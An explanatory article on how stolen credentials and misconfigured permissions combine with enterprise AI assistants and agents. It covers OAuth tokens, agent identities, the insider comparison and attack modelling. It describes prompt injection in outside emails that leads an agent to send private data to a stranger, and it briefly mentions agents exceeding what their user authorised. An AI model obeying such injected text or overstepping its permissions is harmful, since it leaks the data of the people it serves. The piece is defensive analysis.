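# Compromised AI Tools and Leaked Credentials

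## Credentials, permissions and AI tools

Many companies give their staff AI tools that search internal mail and files, and some of these tools can also act in the systems they search. The tools get access through credentials. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. Credential leaks and theft are older than AI tools. The newer question is how much worse a leak becomes when the credential gives access to an AI tool.

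Suppose Ruth, who works in accounts at a mid-sized firm, types her password into a fake sign-in page. The firm doesn't require a second proof of identity, so whoever runs the page can log in as her, read her mail and open her department's shared folders. Stolen logins have always allowed this, but Ruth's account also comes with an AI assistant, a tool that searches a user's or company's data and answers questions or summarises what it finds. The intruder can now ask it about the firm's payments instead of reading through the folders. The assistant gives out only information Ruth could have opened herself, so how much it helps the intruder depends on how long the search would have taken without it and how much Ruth can open without knowing it.

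### Logins, keys and tokens

A login belongs to a person and usually consists of a username and password. Many firms also require a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone (multi-factor authentication).

An application programming interface (API) lets other software use a service. An API key is a program's credential, a long string of characters that it sends with its requests. No one has to type the key or approve its use on a phone, so in the simplest arrangement the service accepts it from anyone who has a copy.

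OAuth tokens were introduced so that people would not have to give their passwords to outside applications. Before that, according to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an application that needed something from a person's account had to store that person's password, typically in readable form. This gave the application far more access than it needed. The person could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. A break-in at any one of these applications exposed everything the password protected.

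In Hardt's example of access without sharing a password, a printing service needs a user's photos from a photo site. The user signs in directly with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. That server issues the printing service an access token, which the service presents to the photo site to get the photos. The printing service never receives her password. Her approval is an OAuth grant, a user's permission for one application to use their account in another through tokens that work without the password.

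Each token has a scope, a list of what it allows its holder to do. The server that issues the tokens defines these permissions, so a scope can cover one calendar or a person's entire mailbox, and a user who clicks "approve" may not notice which.

Access tokens expire, so the server may also issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for a new access token without asking the user to approve again. According to *Refresh tokens*, a page of Microsoft's developer documentation, a refresh token lasts 90 days by default, or 24 hours for applications that run entirely inside a web page. Each time an application uses a refresh token, it receives a new one, and Microsoft does not cancel the old one at that point.

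A stolen refresh token isn't always usable by itself. An application that runs on a company's server can keep a secret, and under Hardt's rules it must prove its identity whenever it uses a refresh token. A thief who copies only the token therefore can't use it, but one who breaks into the server may well find both the token and the secret, since such applications store them there.

What happens when the user changes the password? Microsoft's rules for refresh tokens depend on how the user signed in and where the application runs:

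| Event | App on the user's device, password sign-in | App on the user's device, other sign-in | App on a server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password expires | still works | still works | still works |
| User changes the password | ends | still works | still works |
| Administrator resets it in the Azure portal | ends | still works | still works |
| Administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | ends | ends | ends |
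| User signs out everywhere at once | still works | still works | still works |
| User or administrator revokes the tokens | ends | ends | ends |

The two administrator rows are odd because the same action has different effects depending on which Microsoft console the administrator uses. The other rows follow from the design of OAuth, which separated applications from the password so that a user could drop one application and keep the others. As a result, a new password no longer cuts off any applications that run on servers. If Ruth had connected a meeting-notes service to her mail last spring, and the intruder had taken that service's tokens and secret, changing her password would not shut the intruder out. Somebody would have to revoke the grant, and Microsoft warns that access can continue for some time after revocation starts.

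The meeting-notes service's access is an example of a non-human identity, an account or key used by software instead of a person. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, also includes service accounts (accounts that exist only for programs), API keys and OAuth applications. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* repeats one security company's figure of 144 non-human identities for every human user, while NHI Mgmt Group's *OWASP NHI Top 10 reframes machine identity risk for enterprises* repeats another's, that they can outnumber people 100 to one. Both figures come from companies that sell products for managing these identities, so a reader can safely conclude only that software accounts are very numerous.

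### How an AI tool reaches data

An AI tool can borrow the identity of the person who is using it, or it can have an identity of its own.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can reach only the data that its user has permission to open. When the user types a request, Microsoft explains, Copilot searches the mail, chats and documents available to that user. It adds what it finds to the request, sends both to a language model and returns the model's answer. An organisation's sign-in rules, including any multi-factor requirement, apply to Copilot as they do to the rest of the office software. But once an intruder has signed in as a user, Copilot's answers draw on everything that user may open.

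An AI tool with its own identity can run without a user present. Microsoft gives the example of a background program that summarises system events overnight. An administrator assigns permissions to the program itself, and individual users' permissions do not apply. This suits unattended jobs, but WWT's *Agentic AI Architecture and Identity Implications using Microsoft Entra* argues that it suits a chat window badly, using the example of a program called "Research-agent". If Research-agent answers questions from staff but fetches the material with its own token, that token does not reflect what the person asking may see, so a trainee and a director could get the same answer.

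The usual remedy is a token exchange, which Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes. The user signs in, and the application passes her token to the AI tool. The tool sends her token and proof of its own identity to Microsoft's identity service, which checks that the two belong together and issues a new token that lets the tool access the one resource it needs on her behalf. The tool can also use a refresh token to keep working in the background.

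With that last option, an agent's refresh token will survive the user's own password change if the rules in the table apply to agents unchanged. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer pages, all agents on this platform count as server-side applications that keep their own secrets. The conclusion about refresh tokens is an inference from two sets of documentation, not a test result.

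### How an agent calls tools

An AI agent is an AI tool that also takes actions, such as sending mail, running code or changing records. In an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a chat model writes a travel plan, while an agent buys the tickets and books the hotel. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* lists four parts of an agent: a language model that makes the decisions, a loop that feeds each result into the next decision, a memory, and tools.

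"Tool" here means any operation the model may request, such as querying a database or adding a calendar entry. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model produces a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model reads the result and may then make another request.

Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol as a common standard for this exchange in November 2024, and hundreds of companies have since adopted it, according to Kong and colleagues. In the version described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the program around the model, called the client, asks a server which tools it offers. The model picks one, the client calls it, and the server returns the result. The client can attach a credential to each request, and the server may then list only the tools that the credential's scopes permit. The client's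 credentials therefore set the outer limit on what an agent can do, whatever the model requests.

Human approval can be a further limit. The protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the user what it is about to send, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. These are "should" clauses, which are weaker than "must" in such standards, and the protocol leaves the design of the user interface to whoever builds the product. Some agents will therefore ask before they send a message and others will not.

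An AI tool is compromised when an intruder controls it, can give it instructions, or holds its credentials. What the intruder gains depends on the tool's reach, meaning everything its identity can read or change, directly or through other systems.

### Two faults to start from

Breaches of this kind start from one of two faults, and they call for different repairs.

A leaked credential can let the wrong person use permissions that may have been sensible for its owner. Aembit describes a developer who leaves a company. The company closes her account, but one of her old API keys is still in a code repository, and such keys often stay valid indefinitely. The fix is to cancel the key.

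The other is a misconfigured permission, where every credential is held by the right person or program but one of them gives too much access. Suppose someone at Ruth's firm meant to share a folder of salary data with three people but shared it with the whole company. Copilot draws on any company data that a user has at least view permission for, so a colleague who asks an innocent question about pay bands may get the salaries in reply. Security teams call it oversharing when data is open to more people or programs than need it. Research-agent is a program with the same fault, because it uses a single token for every questioner. Cancelling credentials would not help in either case, since somebody has to go through the permissions and narrow them.

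Microsoft leaves this job to its customers. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Microsoft's 18 August guidance update keeps the rule that existing permissions decide what Copilot can show.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, also treats the two faults separately. Its 2025 list for non-human identities has one entry for leaked secrets and another for identities with too many privileges, NHI Mgmt Group reports. The two faults often occur in the same incident, though. A leak that might take a company an afternoon to deal with if the key has a narrow scope may lead to the loss of its customer database if the scope is broad.

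### What the AI tool is doing, and whose it is

An AI tool can play three quite different parts in a breach.

To do its job, an AI service may hold keys and tokens for many accounts, and a thief who takes them can use them without ever running the AI. Microsoft's platform for agents concentrates this risk in a template object called a "blueprint", which holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent made from it. Individual agents have no credentials of their own. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) concludes that a compromise of one blueprint's credentials may affect all the agents under it. Any service that stores credentials in a similar way would carry this risk, whether or not it uses AI.

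An AI tool can be used to read data. Ruth's assistant, for example, finds, sorts and summarises what her account can already open. It may help an intruder work faster, and perhaps find things they would not have known to look for.

An AI tool can also be an agent that sends messages or changes records. An intruder who compromises it may then be able to take such actions as well as obtain information. Several people have compared an AI tool in this position to a dishonest employee, a comparison discussed in the theory section.

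One product can play all three roles at once. Breach reports often say only that "AI was involved", but they would be more useful if they named the role or roles the product played.

A description of an incident should also say who owns the AI. Suppose an intruder has logged in to the mailbox of Ruth, an employee. The intruder could have the firm's assistant summarise her mail, or copy the mail and have a private model summarise it. Switching off the firm's assistant would stop only the first method. If the assistant is Copilot, the first method also leaves a trail at the firm, because Copilot stores a user's prompts and its responses in that user's chat history, which administrators can search. The intruder may be able to read Ruth's earlier questions there too. A private model leaves no such trail at the firm. Stored credentials are a concern mainly when the AI belongs to the victim or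 the victim's supplier, because an intruder's own AI holds nothing of the victim's until a theft has already succeeded.

The following sections sort their evidence by which of the three roles the AI played and whether it belonged to the victim or the intruder.

### Prompt injection

An intruder can sometimes influence an AI tool without holding any credential for it. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI tool reads so that the tool treats it as an instruction. It works because the language model receives the user's request and the documents the tool has fetched together as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority. Anyone who can email Ruth can therefore put instructions in the text her assistant reads. If the assistant follows them, it acts with Ruth's access. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has been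 led to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

An AI agent can also do damage without an intruder, for instance by deleting the wrong records or exceeding what its user authorised. Evidence about this separate problem is not evidence of how much an AI tool adds to the damage a stolen credential can do.

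## What theory says about combining a credential with an AI tool

### The insider comparison

Security companies have begun to call AI agents insiders, their term for employees and contractors who could harm an organisation from within. In Techzine's *AI agents are the perfect insider*, Helmut Reisinger, who runs the European business of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the description in the title because an agent has access to sensitive data and never sleeps. Lagonsin (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks expands AI agent security project*, reports that the company now uses the term "agentic insiders". If the comparison holds, methods that organisations developed against dishonest staff should also work against compromised agents.

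Standard definitions of an insider depend mainly on access. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation, even accidentally. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) likewise includes people who misuse their access "maliciously or unintentionally", and the US government definition in NIST's glossary entry *insider threat* uses the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly". Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the research and found that most definitions do not require malice.

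Read strictly, these definitions cover only people, but the features they describe fit an AI agent fairly well. An agent works with credentials that the organisation issued, and other systems accept its requests as they would an employee's. The organisation also trusts the agent as it trusts an insider. CISA's examples of insiders include vendors and repair staff with continuing access, and a firm that connects an agent to its mail has given it at least as much access.

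A thief with Ruth's password has her access but not her experience. Ruth knows who approves large payments and where her department keeps its contracts. CISA counts this sort of familiarity, along with knowledge of pricing, strategy and weaknesses, as part of what makes someone an insider. An AI assistant can supply some of this knowledge on request, so an intruder with a stolen login and an assistant is closer to a real insider than one with the login alone.

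An insider's motives don't carry over to an AI agent. CISA lists personal gain and grievance, such as over a missed promotion or a dismissal, and colleagues can sometimes notice these. DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* (2024), a US defence training text, cites a report on known American spies in which 80% had shown worrying behaviour and 25% had gone through a life crisis. The 80% may overstate how often the signs appear, because the report covers only spies who were caught. An agent has no grievance to notice. The intruder behind it may have one, but the firm's managers never meet the intruder.

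Deterrence fails for a similar reason. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access. Such a rule discourages abuse by making room for human judgement. An employee who has to type a reason before opening a customer's file may reconsider, but an agent will produce a reason and open the file.

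An agent also works faster than a person. Reisinger told Techzine that the average time between a break-in and the theft of data had fallen from nine days to one day over three years, and that his company's fastest case took 72 minutes. He attributes much of the drop to AI, but the figures don't separate AI from other causes, and his company sells products for securing agents.

So the comparison supports limiting access but gives little support to looking for unhappy staff. CISA's guidance has a gap here. The agency revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the guide discusses AI only as a means of deceiving employees, and otherwise deals with matters such as behavioural warning signs and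 difficult departures. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that "insider" should now include AI agents.

Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, whom SecureWorld also quotes, sorts insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. A compromised AI tool belongs in the third group, like a clerk who acts on a forged letter, so "dishonest employee" is also the wrong kind of insider for most of these cases.

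*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar distinction formally. In its definitions, an agent harms its owner when its actions leave the owner worse off. The harm is direct if the agent was the immediate cause, and indirect if an outsider manipulated the agent into causing it. As written, the two definitions overlap, since a manipulated agent can still be the immediate cause. Neither covers an intruder who logs in as Ruth and asks her assistant ordinary questions, because nobody has manipulated the assistant and it is working as designed.

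### More access or only more speed

In an interview with The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, Wendi Whitmore, the chief security intelligence officer at Palo Alto Networks, calls the AI agent "the new insider threat". She worries most about what she calls the superuser problem, in which a firm gives an agent broad permissions and the agent can then chain together access to several sensitive systems without the security team's knowledge. She also says that intruders used to spend their first hours in a network looking for administrators' credentials, but now go straight to the company's internal language model and query it.

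The example she offers for this last claim doesn't support it. She points to break-ins Anthropic documented in 2025, in which Chinese spies automated their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The intruders brought that tool with them, so the case isn't evidence of what they could get from a victim's own model. Another of her predictions concerns agents that approve transactions or contracts in place of executives, and she says her company has not yet seen this in an investigation.

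By contrast, Vectra AI's *Top Questions Security Teams Ask about Copilot for M365* (2024) concludes that an intruder who takes over an account gains "no new capability per se" from Microsoft's assistant except speed. Vectra AI sells a product that detects misuse of Copilot and so had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, which gives its concession some weight. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) similarly says that AI lets adversaries accelerate and scale techniques that exploit poor basic security.

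Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides having different tools in mind. Whitmore's superuser is an agent with broad permissions of its own, while Vectra AI was writing about an assistant that has only the permissions of whoever has signed in. The agent can give an intruder access that the stolen account never had, but the assistant can add harm only by making the account's existing access easier to use.

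### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a clear account of how a program can give someone access they don't have, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run, let users name a file for debugging information. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it gave the program permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, where the statistics file was.

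The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records, even though the user had no such permission.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could block writes to other people's directories, but users had good reasons to request them. It could block writes to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Tymshare kept adding conditions to its rules on opening files until they needed fourteen logical operators, and each change either created a new security hole or broke a working program.

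He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and authority from Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare first let programs switch between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may have access to a particular object. Under this scheme, a user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for a file, and the compiler writes to that file. A user without a ticket for the billing file can't direct output to it, even if they know its name.

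Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies the same remedy to AI agents, which the company expects to multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". Tickets would help with part of the problem. If an agent receives a ticket for one folder, nobody can get it to open another.

But Hardy's compiler always distinguished the statistics from the user's output, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which was which. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's request from instructions in a stranger's email, which is why prompt injection works. Even if Ruth's agent holds one ticket for her mailbox and another for sending messages, text in an outside email may lead it to use both for the sender's benefit. Capabilities only limit what the agent can do once it is misled.

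In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they call the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to integrity of information flow, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence what a program does with its authority. AI agents have trouble meeting this requirement because their purpose is to read input and act on it.

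### Least privilege

Hardy's compiler needed to write one file but had permission to write a whole directory. This broke Saltzer and Schroeder's earlier principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that following the principle limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to examine when a privilege may have been misused.

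Goel (2026) restates this for AI in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*. He considers the environment an agent runs in and the authority it has there, as well as its model and tools. Even without a software bug, risk arises when an agent has more authority than its task needs and uses that authority to act through its tools, particularly if untrusted text has influenced those actions.

The minimum privileges an office agent needs are hard to define. A compiler has a fixed job, so someone can list the files it needs. An office agent may have to help with whatever its user asks, in which case the minimum is close to all of the user's privileges. Goel concedes that designers find it hard to limit an agent's authority without defeating its purpose. One way around this is to grant privileges for each task and withdraw them afterwards. That works for a task such as "file this invoice", where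 someone can say in advance what it needs, but less well for "find out why the March figures are wrong".

### The intersection rule

Research-agent broke this principle by using one token for everyone who asked it questions. Goel gives the example of an agent that uses company-wide credentials to serve all of a company's developers. He points out that an intruder who takes over one developer's account can also use the agent's wider access.

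Suppose Ruth's firm has an agent with its own identity, which can read the staff handbook, the invoices, the salaries and the contracts. Call this set of four data collections A, and call whatever a given person can open directly U.

| Person | Can open directly (U) | Can get from the agent if it ignores who is asking (A) | Can get from the agent if both must have permission (A ∩ U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
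| Trainee | handbook | handbook, invoices, salaries, contracts | handbook |
| Ruth | handbook, invoices, her mailbox | handbook, invoices, salaries, contracts | handbook, invoices |
| Director | handbook, invoices, salaries, contracts, board minutes | handbook, invoices, salaries, contracts | handbook, invoices, salaries, contracts |

If the agent does not check who is asking, each person can reach everything in the union of the two sets, A ∪ U. The trainee can then reach four collections instead of one, and an intruder can read the salaries through the trainee's account without needing the director's.

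This makes a breach more likely as well as larger. Suppose the firm has 200 staff, three of them may open the salary file, and each account independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. Without the agent, the chance that an intruder gets into at least one of the three accounts with access is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With the agent, an intruder can reach the file through any of the 200 accounts, even though the file's permissions haven't changed, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

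Under the safe rule, shown in the last column, the agent may fetch something only if both it and the person asking have permission to open it. Checking the user's permission protects the firm from the person asking, so the trainee can't use the agent to read the salaries. The check on the agent's own permission protects the user from the agent. The director can open the board minutes but the agent can't, so a stranger who misleads the director's agent by email can't use it to get them. An agent that inherits all of its user's permissions, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, has only the first protection.

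Goel recommends supplying the user's half with the kind of token that Microsoft's token exchange issues. He notes that these tokens take more work to manage and leave the agent less able to act alone.

The rule is harder to apply in some cases. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a system should check every access and be sceptical of shortcuts that rely on an earlier check. An agent that stores the salary file in its memory while helping the director, and then answers the trainee from memory, would break the rule without reopening the file. In a shared chat channel, the agent has to consider everyone who can read the answer, so the safe set is the intersection of A with the permissions of every member. An overnight job has no user, so only A limits it, and the firm has to keep A small by hand. The rule also does nothing about oversharing, because it relies on existing permissions.

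A single shared identity also makes it harder to trace actions to individual users after a breach. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the entity that receives permissions is also the unit of accountability. If the only identity in the records is the agent's, the firm can see that the agent opened the salary file 300 times but not for whom.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The intersection rule protects Ruth's firm against misuse by Ruth. It gives less protection against a stranger who emails her, since Ruth and her agent are both allowed to read her mail. To cover the stranger, the firm would have to add the stranger's permissions to the intersection whenever the stranger's text might be influencing the agent. A stranger has no permissions inside the firm, so the intersection would be empty. Under a strict version of the rule, an agent that has read an outside email may not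 touch anything internal until it has finished with that email and discarded the text. Most firms would find such an agent useless, and the practical rules are attempts to keep more of its usefulness.

In 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described a dangerous combination that he called the "lethal trifecta". An agent has it if it can read private data, takes in text from people its owner has no reason to trust, and can send information out. An outsider can then write text that instructs the agent to send them the private data. The theft fails if any of the three is missing. For example, suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and its owner's files but can only display answers to its owner. It may give a misleading answer, but it can't send the files to anyone else.

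Goel calls this a composition risk, meaning that each step is acceptable but the order in which the agent takes them causes harm. A firm might want its agent to fetch a document, summarise it and email the summary. A check that looks at one step at a time would approve all three.

Meta published a similar rule in 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task requires all three, the agent should not work unsupervised, and a person might have to approve its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that can delete records but can't send anything falls outside Willison's trifecta, but Meta's rule still covers it.

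Both rules depend on sorting an agent's abilities correctly, which is difficult. An agent that reads the firm's ledger and emails monthly statements takes in text from strangers, because suppliers wrote the invoice descriptions in the ledger. An assistant with no email function may still be able to send data out if its answers can load material from an outside address. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If it reads public web pages and edits the firm's website, a stranger's text could lead it to publish something damaging, even if it has no access to private data.

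The trifecta describes an outsider with no credential, so it changes when the intruder has one. Someone logged in as Ruth doesn't need to hide instructions in an email, because the assistant treats whatever they type as coming from Ruth. They also don't need the agent to send anything out, because they can read the answer on the screen. Removing the agent's email function or its access to outside text therefore does little against this intruder. Without the email function, they can't have the agent send mail for them, but they can still send it as Ruth themselves.

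A stolen login also makes some trusted text untrustworthy. A firm might reasonably let its agents act on documents its own staff wrote. An intruder with Ruth's account can write such a document and leave it in a folder that the director's agent reads. The intruder already has Ruth's permissions and may gain some of the director's through the agent.

### Harmless records that reveal a secret

In the cases so far, the AI tool gave an intruder access that the stolen account lacked. An assistant that keeps strictly to Ruth's own permissions can't do that, but it may still reveal something that isn't in any file she can open.

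People who design secure databases distinguish two versions of this problem. In the aggregation problem, each item is harmless but the collection is sensitive. One employee's work phone number is not secret, but an intruder might use a complete directory with job titles to choose whom to deceive. In the inference problem, someone works out a protected fact from facts they are allowed to see. Saltzer and Schroeder mention the inference problem when discussing systems that release statistics but protect individual entries, since a person may be able to recover an entry from the statistics.

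Simple arithmetic can reveal a hidden salary. Suppose a firm keeps individual salaries secret but publishes each department's average. The six people in accounts earn an average of £41,500, or £249,000 in total. Tom leaves, and the remaining five earn an average of £40,000, or £200,000 in total. If nothing else changed, Tom earned £49,000.

In an office, the pieces of a secret are more likely to be in different places. For example, an expense claim might show that the finance director visited Leeds three times in March. An invoice from a law firm that specialises in takeovers might include the name "Project Heron", and a meeting-room calendar might have an entry for "Heron, plant visit, Leeds". Accounts staff can open all three records. Together the records suggest that the company is buying a factory in Leeds, although none of them contains that fact. The permissions on each record are sensible,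 but none cover the combination.

Before AI assistants, the number of possible combinations gave some protection. A store of 50,000 files contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and nearly all of them reveal nothing when combined. An assistant doesn't examine every pair either, but it may fetch two records that mention Heron for the same question, and the language model may connect them. This is most useful to an intruder who already has something to ask about. Someone who has never heard of Heron would need to ask a question that happens to retrieve those records, such as one about unusual legal spending.

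Vectra AI's 2024 tests included a small case of aggregation, in which Copilot could name the people the account's owner communicated with most. Probably no single message contained that list, but each was evidence for it. Vectra AI points out that an intruder could use the list to choose which colleagues to deceive in the owner's name.

Database designers have long known that they can defend against this by restricting access to the link between records. They can also keep a history of what each user has seen and refuse a request that would reveal too much when combined with it. The second defence is difficult because the system has no record of what the user has learned elsewhere. An intruder can also copy the expense claims, invoices and calendar entries and join them with a private model, outside the firm's control. Using the firm's assistant lets the intruder skip the copying, which someone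 might notice.

### What a better search is worth

An assistant can also find things for an intruder, and an example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Ruth's account can open 50,000 files, of which 40 are sensitive. An intruder signs in as Ruth and opens 480 files before somebody notices and locks the account.

If the intruder opens files at random, the expected number of sensitive files opened is 480 × 40 ÷ 50,000, or about 0.4, so in most such break-ins the intruder would find none.

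Now suppose the intruder uses the ordinary search box. One keyword search returns 160 files, including a fifth of the sensitive ones. The intruder has time to open all 160 and finds 8 sensitive files. Finally, suppose the firm has an assistant that returns a list of 100 files, including half of the sensitive ones. The intruder finds 20.

An intruder with the assistant therefore causes about 52 times the loss of one who opens files at random, and 2.5 times the loss of one who uses the search box. The second comparison is fairer because nearly every office system has a search box.

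The answer also depends on how long the intruder has. The table uses the same lists and assumes the sensitive files are spread evenly through each. It leaves out the few files an intruder might find by chance after reaching the end of a list.

| Files opened before detection | Sensitive files found at random | With one keyword search | With the assistant | Assistant compared with keyword search |
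| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.016 | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| 480 | 0.4 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 times |
| 50,000 | 40 | 40 (by opening everything) | 40 (by opening everything) | no gain |

The assistant only saves time for an intruder who is never detected, but it helps a good deal when the intruder has just a few minutes. This suggests that firms that catch intruders quickly should care more about the assistant than slower firms do, even though they lose fewer files with or without it.

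The intruder's skill also matters. The one in the middle row stopped after opening 160 of a possible 480 files. A more determined intruder could run three keyword searches, which together would return 480 files or slightly fewer. If each search catches a fifth of the sensitive files independently of the others, together they catch 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. That is between 19 and 20 files, almost exactly as many as the assistant finds. Independence is a generous assumption, since most keywords will miss a badly named file. Still, the example suggests that an assistant adds most for an intruder who doesn't know what to search for.

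Real products complicate the baseline further. Vectra AI found in 2024 that SharePoint's own search would return some of the same documents as Copilot, though Copilot could search all of Microsoft's office applications at once. The mailbox's own search was better for email because Copilot looked only at subject lines. Microsoft has had more than two years to improve Copilot since then, and the halves and fifths in the example are not measurements of search performance.

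The example also counts files opened, but an assistant can summarise a document without the intruder opening it. Whether anyone notices then depends on what the firm records. According to Vectra AI, the audit log in 2024 showed who had used Copilot and when, but not what they had asked, and it listed the material returned only when that came from SharePoint. Investigators could recover the questions from stored chats, but slowly. If the firm's alarm goes off after 480 opened files and summaries don't count, the intruder may have much longer than the example allows.

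### The objection that an assistant adds no permissions

An assistant that borrows its user's identity shows an intruder only what that user could open. Someone who runs an office system might therefore blame the permissions rather than the assistant. If Ruth shouldn't be able to open the salary file, the firm should fix the file's permissions, and if she should, losing it is a result of her password being stolen. But an agent can give someone data that their own permissions wouldn't allow if it answers everyone with one identity of its own, or if a stranger's text leads it to use Ruth's access.

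In the case of Ruth's assistant, the reply is that security has always depended on how much work an action takes as well as on whether it is possible. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the "work factor", the effort needed to get round a protection compared with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, so the password is adequate against that person. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second, so the same password, protecting the same permissions, is not adequate against it.

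Overshared files rely on a similar protection, which is other people's ignorance. Saltzer and Schroeder note that ignorance, like contracts and barbed wire, may provide some of the protection that a computer system doesn't. A salary file that everyone at a firm can open is safe in practice as long as nobody thinks to look for it. An assistant that searches everything makes the file much easier to find. Many firms depend on ignorance, often without knowing it, although the same paper supports the principle that a good design shouldn't depend on an attacker's ignorance. Switching on an assistant removes that protection before anyone has replaced it.

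Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that the work factor is often impossible to calculate, because an attacker may be waiting for a chance failure that nobody can predict. The effort an attacker spends searching is somewhat easier to measure, but it is also easy to overlook. An attack graph that records only which steps are possible for an intruder looks the same with or without an AI assistant.

Both sides recommend tidying permissions, and the invented firm illustrates the effect. Suppose it cuts the number of sensitive files open to Ruth's account from 40 to 4. If the search rates stay the same, the assistant now finds 2 files instead of 20, and the keyword search finds 0.8 instead of 8. The assistant still finds 2.5 times as many files as the keyword search, but the difference falls from 12 files to 1.2. The assistant therefore makes the old job of tidying permissions more urgent.

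## How security teams model combined failure paths

A firm cutting back permissions has to choose which to remove first. It can't judge each permission alone, because a minor one may let an intruder take the next step. Security teams therefore draw attack paths, which are chains of steps from first entry to harm in which each step makes the next possible. They have several kinds of diagram for this, and the newest include AI agents.

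### Attack trees

The simplest diagram has a single goal at the top and the ways to achieve it on branches below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. An intruder can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each method becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. Branches are alternatives unless the analyst marks them as steps that must all succeed. For instance, to eavesdrop on the combination, an intruder has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

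The analyst then gives each of the lowest branches a value, such as its cost to the intruder, and works upwards. If the branches are alternatives, the goal above them takes the cost of the cheapest. If all of them must succeed, it takes their sum. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Schneier then supposes that paying this person more raises the cost of a bribe to $80,000, which makes a $60,000 threat the cheapest such attack. The higher pay adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

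Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. It showed that spying on the owner's computer was much easier than breaking the encryption, so a longer key would have done little for security, even though people worried about key length.

Recording the time each step takes also lets an attack tree represent an assistant that reveals nothing its user couldn't find by hand. Suppose an attacker has to sign in as Ruth and then find the salary file. If finding the file takes four hours by hand and five minutes with the assistant, the tree has the same two steps either way, but the total time falls by nearly four hours.

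A person has to think of every branch in an attack tree. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to extend, perhaps several times over a few months, and concedes that it may still be missing an attack. The tree's values go out of date as attacks become easier. Each goal needs its own tree, although trees can share parts.

### Attack graphs that software builds

In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and colleagues (2002) used software to draw attack graphs because they considered drawing them by hand impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted the paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, a report to the US Air Force.

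A node in this kind of graph is a state of the whole network: which services are running, which machines trust each other, and how much control the intruder has over each machine. An edge, the arrow between two nodes, is one attack step. The analyst describes what each step requires and what it changes, then states a rule that should always hold, such as "the intruder never controls the database machine". A model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, looks for violations of that rule. Ordinary model checkers report one violation. The modified version returned all of them, and its designers proved that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model and only states that an attack passes through.

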